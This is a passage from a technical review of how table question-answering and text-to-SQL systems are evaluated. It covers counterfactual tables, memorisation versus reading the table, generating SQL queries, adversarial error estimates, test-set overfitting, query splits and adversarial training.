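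Memory and blind guessing probably explain only part of the drop. When Zhou and colleagues removed the table, TAPEX still answered 8.84% of the reasoning questions in WikiTableQuestions correctly. Such answers become wrong when an edit changes the correct answer, which would account for roughly 9 of the 24 points TAPEX lost. The share could be larger if TAPEX recalls some answers only when the table is present.

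Binder did best because GPT-3.5 only writes the query, which a program then runs. If the query selects the candidate with the fewest votes, it returns the right name whatever the numbers are. When GPT-3.5 answered directly, it had to compare the numbers itself, and the difference was more than twice as large. TAPAS also uses a separate tool for its final arithmetic. It still has to pick the right cells, but its input includes the numerical rank of each value, which should make comparisons easier.

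Zhou and colleagues conclude that Binder and TAPAS are among the most robust systems for both kinds of edit. That overstates Binder's robustness, since it had the second-highest variation of the six systems when the answer stayed the same. GPT-3.5 may write a slightly different query each time, which would produce some variation under any edit.

A low variation percentage can also reflect low accuracy. On TAT-QA, TAPEX had a variation percentage of 8.38% when the answer changed, lower than Binder's 9.50%. But TAPEX answered only 10.17% of the questions correctly before the change, so it may have lost as many as four fifths of its correct answers. Binder started at 41.19% and can have lost at most a quarter.

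### A football database and its counterfactual twin

The FREB-TQA edits changed the cells used in the calculation, whether or not a model was likely to know the original values. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Xinzhi Wang and Chunwei Liu, June 2026) introduced ContraTable, which pairs a database of real football transfers from 2023 to 2025 with a copy altered to contradict well-known facts. The database also covers the players, clubs, countries and games involved.

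In the copy, Wang and Liu changed countries' capitals, continents and football confederations; clubs' countries, leagues and stadiums; and players' citizenship, birth details, height and preferred foot. They rotated real names and categories among the entries, so that one country might get another's capital and no entry kept its original value. They shifted numbers and dates slightly. They left the records of transfers and game events unchanged, along with all the links between tables.

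GPT-5.5 drafted the question templates, people revised them, and a program computed the answers. Each of the 214 templates produced one question for each database, at one of three levels:

- 61 lookups, which need one row of one table, such as a club's stadium
- 79 joins, which follow a link between tables, for instance from a player to a country and then to its capital
- 74 questions of temporal reasoning, which first require finding the relevant rows, for example by sorting a player's transfers by date

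The prompt contained the rows needed for the answer and some randomly chosen others. It included instructions to "Use only the CSV tables below" and to give a short answer with a brief explanation, but no instruction to reason step by step. It didn't identify the tables' source database. GPT-4o then graded the answer and the explanation together against the reference answer and the supporting rows.

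GPT-5.4-Mini scored 100% on lookups in both databases. Its accuracy fell from 94.94% to 84.81% on joins and from 77.03% to 58.11% on temporal reasoning. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell only from 94.59% to 89.19% on temporal reasoning. The percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers, on the original and then the counterfactual database:

| Model | Lookups (61) | Joins (79) | Temporal reasoning (74) |
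|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60 → 61 | 75 → 70 | 70 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 61 → 61 | 75 → 67 | 57 → 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 → 59 | 71 → 55 | 49 → 41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59 → 60 | 73 → 57 | 44 → 33 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 56 → 53 | 59 → 34 | 34 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54 → 42 | 62 → 28 | 30 → 23 |

GPT-5.4-Mini's largest drop is 14 questions out of 74, and Gemini's drop at the same level is 4. Wang and Liu don't report how many questions switched in each direction, so we can only estimate the uncertainty roughly. If we cautiously treat the two sets of questions as independent samples, GPT-5.4-Mini's drop of 19 points has a 95% interval from about 4 to 34 points. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Gemini's drop could easily be due to chance. Even if four of its answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, which would be the strongest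 possible evidence of a real effect, chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

Wang and Liu conclude that models become less faithful to the table as the reasoning gets harder. The step from lookups to joins supports this, but for seven of the ten models they tested, the drop was larger on joins than on temporal reasoning. They point out that weaker models had fewer right answers to lose on the hardest questions. Another likely reason is that the hardest questions often involve sorting or counting transfer records, which were the same in both databases.

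### How much of the gap is memory?

Wang and Liu attribute the gap to models falling back on what they learned in training. They read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that in many cases the model had started to justify its answer with real-world knowledge. This is direct evidence of recall, but they don't say how many cases there were.

They leave two stronger checks to future work. One is a closed-book baseline, in which each model answers the questions without any tables. This would show which facts the model has memorized, and a small model may well not have memorized a defender's height. The other is a count of the wrong answers that match the original database.

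That count would clearly distinguish the explanations. GPT-5.4-Mini got 17 temporal questions wrong on the original database and 31 on the counterfactual one. If the 14 extra errors came from answering with real-world facts instead of table values, about 45% of the 31 wrong answers should match the original database. If counterfactual tables are simply harder to work with, few of the wrong answers should match it.

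In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) counted how often models' wrong answers about passages of text matched the real-world answer. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, then produced ten fictitious versions of every passage with the same structure but invented names and new numbers and dates. All nine models they tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the real-world answer (about 6 of 325 for Claude Sonnet 4.6).

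A gap in accuracy between real and altered material doesn't show that models are giving remembered answers. The comparison with ContraTable is imperfect, however, because ContraTable keeps familiar names and changes the facts about them, while the fully fictitious passages contain no familiar names that might prompt a memory. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Passages that mixed real and invented details were harder than wholly invented ones, which suggests that conflict with memory causes additional errors.

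Memory can make a model more accurate on original tables than on edited ones even when none of its wrong answers match the real-world facts. Suppose a model misreads the Gold column but knows that Russia won the most golds. It can answer correctly from memory on the original table. After an edit that makes France the winner, the same misreading might lead it to answer "Hungary". That looks like an ordinary mistake, although memory is the reason the model did better on the original.

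An experiment on data cleaning, the task of finding and repairing errors in a table, shows how large this kind of help can be. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, used a table of films in which 190 cells listed three consecutive years instead of one. (This Yang is not the lead author of *TableFormer*.) DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the correct year in 91% of these cells, but in only 18% when the researchers replaced the names with invented ones and left the years alone. Always choosing the middle year would have been correct 88% of the time in both versions, so the model had evidently relied on recognizing the films.

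A model could use recall for an intermediate step in ContraTable's harder questions. To find the capital of a player's country, it should look up the player's citizenship in one table and the capital in another. If it already knows the player's citizenship, it can skip the first lookup and still answer correctly on the original database. On the counterfactual database, it will look up the capital of the wrong country. Its answer will be wrong but won't match the real-world answer, so even Wang and Liu's proposed count would miss it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ran related experiments with multi-step problems in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* and found that models often relied only on their stored knowledge.

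Part of the gap may have causes other than recall. A counterfactual table can appear to contain mistakes, such as a club playing in a league named after another country, and a careful reader might hesitate over them. FREB-TQA included harmless edits to measure how much any change of values disturbs a system, but ContraTable has no such control. Wang and Liu also filled in the names separately for each database, so some paired questions may ask about different players or clubs.

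The grader, GPT-4o, is another possible source of error because it also knows the real facts. Wang and Liu checked samples of its judgements by hand and revised its instructions several times, but they give no error rate. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) shows that the choice of grader can matter a lot. In its test, language models turned true, counterfactual and fictional facts into sentences. One grader model rated the counterfactual sentences only 0.05 points lower than the true ones on a scale from 1 to 5. With a different grader, the difference was three to four times larger.

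ContraTable shows fairly convincingly that small models do worse when a table contradicts familiar facts and the question needs more than a lookup. Recall probably causes some of the loss, but the published results can't show how much.

### An altered film credit and larger models

ContraTable tests only small models, and its two commercial ones are the cheaper versions in their families. No published test of question answering on counterfactual tables appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is in another part of the data-cleaning study, published in November 2026, which includes the two checks missing from ContraTable.

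Yang and colleagues gave well-known films the wrong director. One row, for example, lists Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. They scored a model as correct if it kept the false name, and recorded how often it replaced that name with the real director's. They used 57 films whose directors all four commercial models could name when asked separately. As a control, they used the same rows with invented film titles.

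Each model cleaned the tables twice, once with a standard prompt to correct errors and leave correct cells alone, and once with an added instruction to prioritize evidence in the table over real-world knowledge.

| Model | Real director restored, standard prompt | Real director restored, table-first prompt | Director changed for invented titles, standard | Director changed for invented titles, table-first |
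|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 | 14 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 | 10 | 1 |

None of the changes to the invented films produced the real director of the matching film, so the rewrites in the first two columns must come from memory triggered by the film's title.

The results for the standard prompt are hardly failures, since someone who asks a model to clean a film table would probably want it to correct a false credit for *Taken*. The table-first prompt is closer to ContraTable's instruction to use only the tables. With that prompt, GPT-6.1-Sol overwrote the table in none of 57 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, while Qwen3.8-Max overwrote it in 40% of cases.

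Larger models don't necessarily follow the table more closely. Of three open Qwen2.5 models, the smallest gave the real director instead of the one in the table for 7 of the 52 films whose director it could recall, under the standard prompt. The two larger models did so for 38 of 55 and 37 of 53, and the table-first prompt reduced these numbers only to 35 and 32. The commercial models also recall the facts well, but the instruction changes their answers much more.

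The kind of fact matters too. Under the standard prompt, no model restored the real city for more than 4.2% of the hospitals or 14.0% of the breweries whose cities it had memorized. Models may associate a film title with its director more strongly than a brewery's name with its city.

These rates probably overstate the risk in question answering, because a model cleaning a table is expected to look for errors, while a model answering a question only has to read the table. The commercial models also ran with extended reasoning off or set low, and Yang and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini. The experiment does show that some large models let memory override a table even when explicitly told not to, and that at least one can avoid this.

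### Writing a query instead of an answer

If a model writes a query and a database runs it, the values in the answer come from the table. In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (June 2025), Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues compared this approach with direct answering. They built a database from Wikipedia's summary boxes on athletes and filled in question templates such as "At what age did [Athlete] win his most recent [Tournament] [Medal Type]?" Their test set had 578 questions about the original data and 699 about altered versions.

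For direct answering, the model received the athlete's table. For SQL, it received the database's column names and types and a few sample rows, but not the data it was asked about. The "matched examples" in the table below are worked examples chosen to resemble the question.

| Method | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, altered | Gap | Gemini 1.5 Pro, original | Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
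| No table | 25.09% | 12.16% | 12.93 | 19.90% | 13.45% | 6.45 |
| Direct answer, fixed examples | 56.57% | 42.35% | 14.22 | 52.91% | 39.92% | 12.99 |
| Direct answer, step-by-step reasoning | 69.90% | 48.50% | 21.40 | 66.46% | 55.75% | 10.71 |
| Python program written from the table | 56.40% | 47.07% | 9.33 | 53.83% | 46.20% | 7.63 |
| SQL, fixed examples | 65.22% | 60.94% | 4.28 | 59.08% | 55.52% | 3.56 |
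| SQL, matched examples | 71.63% | 68.67% | 2.96 | 65.29% | 65.13% | 0.16 |

The first row is a closed-book baseline, which ContraTable lacks. Without any table, GPT-4o answered a quarter of the original questions correctly but only half that share of the altered ones, so it knew, or could guess, a good number of the real answers. The 13-point gap without a table is close to the 14-point gap for direct answers with fixed examples, as we would expect if GPT-4o still used that knowledge when it had the table.

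Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o much more on the original data than on the altered data. Recall of whole answers can't easily explain the resulting 21-point gap. But a model that can't recall how old an athlete was when they won a particular medal may still recall their birth year and use it in the calculation instead of the altered year in the table.

The gaps for SQL are small enough to be sampling error, which is about five points either way. The Python method falls in between, at least for GPT-4o. With this method, the model writes a program but has to copy the table's values into it, so it could write a remembered value instead.

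This ordering fits an explanation based on memory, but the two sets of questions were not matched pairs and may have differed in difficulty. Results for Code Llama, an older model for writing code, suggest they did. When it wrote SQL with fixed examples, its score rose from 15.84% on the original questions to 32.62% on the altered ones. (Kulkarni and colleagues describe this improvement as a degradation in their discussion.) The model hadn't seen the data, so the altered values can hardly have helped it. The altered questions were probably easier to turn into queries, at least for that model.

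Differences in table size could also produce what looks like an effect of memory. With fixed examples, GPT-4o's direct answers were right 71.11% of the time on small tables and 46.84% on large ones, while its SQL scores were 73.57% and 70.63%. If the altered questions involved more large tables, direct scores would fall much more than SQL scores. Table size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because GPT-4o's direct score on the altered questions was 42.35%, which is lower than its score on large tables.

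A correct query for the gold-medal question sorts the medal table by Gold and returns the first nation. After the edit that gives France 3 golds, the database returns France, even if the model that wrote the query would confidently answer "Russia" from memory. "Russia" could get into the answer from memory only if the model wrote the name into the query itself.

If a model misinterprets the question and writes a query that sorts by Total instead of Gold, the query returns Russia both before and after the edit. After the edit, Russia is the wrong answer but still matches the real-world one, so a researcher who counted such matches would wrongly attribute the error to memory. Swapping the names of the two nations avoids this confusion, because the faulty query then returns France.

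Misreadings were common in the athletes' database. Even in its best SQL set-up, GPT-4o got more than a quarter of the original questions wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues describe queries that returned a single row when the question asked for all of an athlete's events, ignored a condition such as "after 2015", or referred to columns that didn't exist. Such errors occur on both original and altered data, so they barely affect the gap between the two. A small gap therefore shows that a system takes its values from the table, but not that it understood the question.

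Kulkarni and colleagues also argue that hiding the data leaves "no room for memorization". This slightly overstates the case, because some questions require knowledge that the table doesn't contain. To answer "How many gold medals did the host nation win?" from the medal table, a model has to supply the host's name from memory when it writes the query.

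## What an unbiased error estimate can and cannot reveal

All the tests so far score systems on altered questions or tables, which does not by itself make the scores less biased than ordinary ones. When they introduce SAGE, Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "useful for unbiased evaluation of machine learning systems", citing a paper on image recognition. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, derived an unbiased error estimate from adversarial examples, but it depends on a correction that SAGE's flip rates lack.

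An error estimate is unbiased if its average over all the test sets one might have drawn equals the true error rate. The ordinary test error is unbiased as long as nobody used the test set to build or choose the model. But researchers try many models on the same benchmark and publish the best, so the published score may partly reflect the peculiarities of that test set. Werpachowski and colleagues wanted to detect this problem, which is called test-set overfitting.

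### Weighting the errors

The method starts with an attack that changes test inputs to make the model fail. The attack must not change the correct answer or any input that the model already gets wrong.

Suppose there are only ten possible inputs, A to J, all equally common. The model is wrong on I and J, so its true error rate is 20%. The attack turns F and G into I, turns H into J, and finds nothing for the others.

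| Input | Share before the attack | Share after the attack | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E (right) | 50% | 50% | not needed | 0 |
| F, G and H (right) | 30% | 0% | not needed | 0 |
| I (wrong) | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 10% |
| J (wrong) | 10% | 20% | 1/2 | 10% |

After the attack the model is wrong on 50% of inputs. That figure measures the attack as much as the model. To correct it, Werpachowski and colleagues multiply each error by a weight, h(x) = P(x)/P′(x), where P is the input's original probability and P′ its probability after the attack. The estimate from m test inputs is

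(1/m) × Σ error(xᵢ′) × h(xᵢ′)

where xᵢ′ is the i-th input after the attack and the error is 1 or 0. Each wrong input x turns up with probability P′(x) and then counts P(x)/P′(x), so on average it contributes P(x). Adding this up over all the wrong inputs gives the true error rate, here 20%.

The weights never exceed 1, because the attack only increases the share of inputs the system gets wrong. This makes the weighted estimate less noisy than the ordinary one. In the example, the variance per test input falls from 0.16 to about 0.043, so the weighted estimate is as precise as an ordinary test nearly four times as large. The gain is only in precision, because both estimates are unbiased under the same condition and estimate the same number.

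### Testing for overfitting

If the model and the test set are independent, the two estimates should be close. Suppose instead that someone chose the model because it got everything right on the test set A, B, F, G, H. The ordinary test error is zero, but the attack turns F, G and H into errors with weights 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2, so the weighted estimate is (7/6)/5, or 23%. The estimates differ because the attack reaches inputs outside the test set.

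Five inputs prove nothing, of course. A test set of that size drawn honestly would miss both I and J about a third of the time. Werpachowski and colleagues reject independence at significance level δ only if the gap exceeds

√(2σ² ln(3/δ)/m) + 3U ln(3/δ)/m

where σ² is the variance of the input-by-input differences between the two estimates and U is the range those differences can take, which is 3/2 for attacks like this one. If the pattern in the example held on a larger test set, the gap would be significant at the 5% level from about 105 inputs. With the test set A to E, however, both estimates would be zero at any size, since the attack has no effect on those inputs. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model is not overfitted or that the attack is weak.

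Even when the test detects overfitting, the weighted estimate isn't the true error rate. In an artificial problem, Werpachowski and colleagues trained a classifier partly on its own test data, so that its true error was about 50%. The weighted estimate was higher than the ordinary test error but lower than the true error.

For ImageNet photographs, the attack shifts a picture by up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 120 possible shifts. Shifted pictures are presumably about as common as the originals, so the weight is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbouring pictures that the attack turns into the picture being weighted. On all 1,271,167 training images, the test rejected the hypothesis that the network VGG16 was independent of the images, with 99.9994% confidence. This was a check that the method works, since VGG16 had been trained on those images. On the test set the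 p-value was 0.96, and with 120 retrained copies of another network, ResNet50, it was 1.

The method detected no overfitting to the ImageNet test set. But it also failed to detect overfitting to the training set when it used only about as many training images as there are test images. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have been too weak.

### Why nobody seems to have done this for tables

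SAGE's flip rates are unweighted. For SQLova, they also varied widely depending on which program rewrote the same test questions, so they can't all be unbiased estimates of one error rate.

Adding weights afterwards would be difficult. SAGE breaks both of the method's rules for an attack, because it also rewrites questions that SQLova already gets wrong and doesn't always keep the meaning. The weights also require the probability of each question before and after the attack. Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when the language model GPT-2 predicts the words less well. The average was 816 for the original questions, 710 for SAGE's and 1,596 for questions with any one word swapped. If those averages held for a single 12-word question, SAGE's version would be about five times as probable as the original, and the word-swapped version about 3,000 times less probable. Even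 these ratios would be guesses, because GPT-2's probabilities are not those of WikiSQL's questions.

Then the evaluator has to find every question that the attack could have turned into the one at hand. An image has 120 neighbours to check, but a 12-word question has 360,000 neighbours that differ by one word if the vocabulary has 30,000 words. The attack would have to run on each of them.

Shuffling a table can be undone and keeps the answer, which makes it look more promising, but shuffled tables are much rarer than sorted ones. Even swapping France and Hungary, which tie on every number in the medal table, would break the alphabetical order that compilers often use for ties.

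The method also assumes that every input has one correct label. Text-to-SQL benchmarks are far from meeting this assumption. Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Context Bank*, compared their own list of faulty BIRD entries with an expert audit that had corrected the query for 45.6% of 1,821 training questions. They also found many pairs in which both queries were defensible but followed different conventions, such as one counting records and the other counting distinct customers.

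Werpachowski and colleagues suggested text classification and translation as future applications, but no published work appears to have applied the weights to text or tables since. The most similar test is probably the one Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) used in *SPENCE* to look for contamination. GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each benchmark question, and a program ranked them by how much their grammar differed from the original's. On the rewordings that differed most, the accuracy of all six models fell by more than 10 to 15 points on Spider, released in 2018, but hardly changed on BIRD, released in 2023.

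Safarzadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that models have memorized the older benchmark. Without weights, though, we can't tell from a drop whether models memorized the original questions or the rewordings are simply harder. People judged that just over 85% of a sample of reworded Spider questions kept the original meaning, so faulty rewordings could account for a good part of the drop, although they were no more common among rewordings more distant from the originals. Spider's original questions may also be unusually easy to match to the database, which would make almost any rewording harder.

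### A fair sample keeps the shortcuts

Even if the weights were available and showed no overfitting, that would not reveal whether a system relies on shortcuts, because a shortcut works just as well on new data from the same source.

Imagine a dataset in which 80% of the questions containing the word "most" come with a table sorted so that the correct row is first. The other 20% come with a table of five rows in random order. The results table compares two systems on 1,000 new questions. One always picks the first row, while the other compares the numbers but makes a mistake 16% of the time.

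| System | Right on 800 sorted tables | Right on 200 unsorted tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first row | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Compares the numbers | 672 | 168 | 840 |

Both have an expected accuracy of 84%, and that figure is correct and unbiased. Neither has overfitted to the test set. The fault is in the dataset, so a fresh sample will have the same fault.

Weighting would hide the difference. If an experimenter shuffled the tables, the first-row rule would fail on most of them. Correct weights would then scale those failures down to match the original distribution, in which 80% of tables are sorted, and the estimate would return to 84%. An adversarial test is useful for finding shortcuts because it departs from that distribution, so its result should be biased as an estimate of ordinary accuracy.

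The unsorted tables in the sample distinguish the two systems, 40 to 168, if someone thinks to score those tables separately. If the shortcut works on every table in the dataset, only tables from a different distribution can expose it, and someone has to choose that distribution.

Real benchmarks are repetitive enough for this to matter. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, found that WikiSQL's 77,840 distinct queries follow only 488 patterns. A single pattern, which selects one column where another equals a given value, accounts for 42,816 of the queries. A system tested on WikiSQL therefore sees new tables but mostly needs query patterns it has already seen in training.

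More varied collections are repetitive too. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) replaced all names and values in 20,489 queries with placeholders. This produced 4,587 templates, 605 of which covered 70% of the queries. Most of the queries came from Spider and BIRD, so the figure is better evidence about benchmarks than about what people ask at work.

### Test queries that do not occur in training

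Finegan-Dollak and colleagues changed the distribution by changing how they divided the data. In the usual division, the question split, no question appears in both the training set and the test set. But "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" may be in one set and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" in the other, even though their queries differ only in the course. A query split puts all questions whose queries differ only in such names and numbers in the same set.

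To show how well a system can score on a question split without writing new queries, they built one that can only pick a query template from the training data and fill in the names. They compared it with a neural network that writes the query word by word and can copy words from the question. Each entry gives query accuracy on the question split, then on the query split.

| Dataset | Template filler | Network with copying |
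|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80% → 0% | 70% → 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 46% → 0% | 51% → 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57% → 0% | 71% → 20% |
| Restaurants | 95% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| Scholar (research papers) | 52% → 0% | 59% → 5% |
| Academic (research papers) | 0% → 0% | 81% → 74% |

On the question split of the Advising dataset, a system that cannot compose new queries beat the network. On the query split, 675 of the network's 705 outputs matched other queries in the dataset except for the names. The network had evidently learned to choose among known queries, a shortcut that scores well on the question split.

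However, the zeros may overstate the network's limits. Advising has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, so the network had few examples from which to learn how queries are put together. In Academic, where nearly every question has its own query, the network lost only 7 points, but the questions there are also formulaic and all begin with "return me".

Newer models do better, but some still fall back on learned templates. In *GLARE*, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 100% on two kinds of query that combined familiar parts in new ways, such as chained filters, but 0% on five others, including nested selections. On those five, it wrote the closest template it had learned, which ran without an error but answered a different question.

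Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested models on three splits of a corrected version of Spider. One split tested models on new databases, another on new query templates, and the third on queries longer than any in training. GPT-4 was not trained on the data but received similar questions with their queries as examples. The scores are answer accuracies.

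| Model | New databases | New templates | Longer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 70.9% | 73.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | 73.1% | 69.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 76.5% | 86.0% | 66.4% |

New templates no longer cause anything like the collapse of 2018, but longer queries do, at least for the models trained on short ones. Long queries are harder anyway, so without scores for a model that had seen them in training, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from novelty.

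Li, Pourreza and colleagues addressed this problem in November 2026. They started from 1,501 known BIRD queries and had language models write test questions in which roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters of the query's logic was new. They selected questions so that models without access to the known queries did about equally well at all three levels of new logic. The scores below are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without three similar known queries in the prompt, and for two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on the known queries and one on queries from other databases.

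| Model | Reworded only | A quarter new | Half new | Three quarters new | New database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 76.8% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini, three examples | 99.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen, trained on other queries | 54.4% | 39.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen, trained on known queries | 92.4% | 55.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 48.0% |

A question split mostly measures the "reworded only" column, where Qwen looks excellent. Training on the known queries raised its score by 38 points there, but by only 15.5 when a quarter of the logic was new and by 1 when three quarters was new. Gemini's gain from the examples also mostly disappeared. It still answered about three quarters of the questions without examples, so it was not just choosing among known queries. The group with three quarters new logic has only 100 questions, and language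 models checked the reference queries, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Databases from somewhere else

Spider was designed to test systems on databases that are not in the training data. In *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020) asked whether that was enough. They trained a parser on Spider and WikiSQL, then tested it on Spider's unseen databases and on eight older datasets that others had collected for other purposes. They removed questions with empty answers and many that nobody could answer without training examples from the same dataset. They also estimated how often a question named all the columns needed for its conditions.

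| Dataset | Questions that name the columns | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| GeoQuery | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Academic | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 7.0% | 19.8% |
| IMDB | 4.6% | 24.6% |
| Scholar | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Advising | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| ATIS | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Restaurants | 0.0% | 3.7% |

All nine rows are for unseen databases, so novelty alone cannot explain the range in accuracy. Accuracy tends to be higher in datasets whose questions name the columns more often, which suggests that the parser relied on matching words, as PICARD later did. The datasets also differ in other ways; for example, the ATIS database has 32 tables, while Spider's databases average about five.

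In one of its errors, the parser used a familiar shortcut outside the data where that shortcut had worked. Asked "how many people live in austin", it counted rows instead of reading the population column.

A parser can fail on a new dataset without having used any shortcut, because the dataset may follow different conventions. Suhr and colleagues examined 20 predictions from each of the eight datasets and attributed 26.9% of the errors to ambiguity about which column to return. When a question asks for papers from 2014, for example, Scholar's reference query returns their ID numbers, while the parser returned their titles, which is a reasonable answer.

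The filtering also mattered, because on the full Restaurants dataset a program that always returned an empty table would have scored 51.6%, better than the parser's 45.2%.

The current successors use business databases. *GROUND* (2026) reports that systems with high scores on the older public benchmarks did much worse on company data in both Spider 2.0 and BEAVER. *EntSQL* (2026) goes further, with questions that concern private operational data and can depend on a firm's own rules and reporting conventions.

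On Spider 2.0, at least, the gap has closed quickly. By May 2026, the top score on XLANG Lab's leaderboard for one version of the benchmark was 90.31%. Teams repeatedly submit systems to be tested on that version's 547 fixed questions, so some of the improvement could be test-set overfitting. Without usable weights for text, the method of Werpachowski and colleagues can't measure how much, but testing the systems on new questions about the same databases could.

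## Whether training on adversarial examples removes the shortcuts

Retraining can test why a system fails. Suppose a system answers "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" by taking the first row, and we add tables with shuffled rows to its training data. If it used the first row only because that had always worked, the new examples should lead it to compare the numbers. It should then also handle changes it wasn't trained on, such as a new value in the Gold column. If it learns something narrower, it will handle shuffled rows but still fail on those other changes.

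A model trained on adversarial examples could learn another shortcut instead. Suppose that for questions with "most", the first row is right on 80% of the ten-row training tables and the row with the largest Total is right on 75%. If we add one shuffled copy of each table, the first row is right on only 10% of the copies and 45% of the enlarged set. The largest Total is still right on 75%, so training now favours that rule, which no shuffling test can detect because row order doesn't affect it. A better score on the attack used in training therefore means little without scores on other attacks.

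### A warning from reading comprehension

The clearest example comes from systems that answer questions about passages of text. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to the end of each passage a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. They then retrained a system called BiDAF on passages containing such sentences. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

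| Test passages | Ordinary training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distracting sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distracting sentence at the start, with different fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Moving the distracting sentence from the end of the passage and changing its fake answers (using "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" as a fake person, for example) undid nearly all the improvement from adversarial training. Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. They warn that a model can "overfit the adversary".

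Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, responded by putting the distracting sentences at random positions and drawing the fake answers from the whole training set. Their system was stronger than BiDAF but related to it.

| Training | Original passages | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random position | At start, different fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
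| Ordinary | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| Sentence always at end | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| Random positions, varied fake answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

They argue that if neither the position nor the fake answer identifies the distracting sentence, the system has to learn some deeper way to recognise it. A side experiment supports this better than the main results do. A version trained with distracting sentences only in the middle of the passage scored over 74 when they came at the start or the end, so its skill carried over to new positions.

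But all of these tests insert the same kind of sentence. One of Jia and Liang's examples adds "Tanzania is curbing corruption" to a passage about Kenya. A system could learn to skip sentences that don't fit the passage, which is still easier than checking whether a sentence answers the question. Training on broadly varied examples would remove the shortcuts only if the variation made every one of them fail, and nobody has a complete list of them.

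### SAGE's questions as training data

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on WikiSQL. They trained a small version of SQLova and used SAGE to rewrite the training questions to fool it. They then retrained it on the original questions plus up to 56,000 rewritten ones. In a second version, they aimed the rewritten questions at the larger SQLova instead.

Query accuracy on the ordinary test questions rose from 79.0% to at most 79.6%, about 95 more correct queries out of nearly 16,000. Answer accuracy rose from 84.5% to at most 85.5%. Zhu and colleagues report one figure for each set-up, so some of the gain could be chance variation in training. The query flip rates changed more, at least for SAGE.

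| Attack | Before retraining | Questions aimed at this parser | Questions aimed at the larger parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 16.55% | 10.30% | 14.21% |
| Swap in a nearest neighbour | 27.36% | 25.29% | 25.57% |
| Swap in any word | 53.97% | 53.46% | 51.01% |

When the questions were aimed at the same parser, retraining removed 38% of the flips under SAGE, but only 8% under nearest-neighbour swaps and 1% under any-word swaps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their examples help against "various attacks", but the parser seems to have learned mainly to handle SAGE, which is similar to what happened to BiDAF.

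The word swaps are a poor test of transfer, though, because most of the any-word swaps and more than a third of the nearest-neighbour swaps were invalid. These flip rates would therefore stay high even if training removed every shortcut.

The improvement under SAGE may also overstate what the parser learned. About a fifth of SAGE's questions were invalid, and the training data pair each of them with the original query. A parser trained on many questions like "How many wins have a year later than 1999?" paired with a sum can learn that "how many" means a sum in SAGE's questions. That would lower the flip rate without helping the parser interpret questions from other sources.

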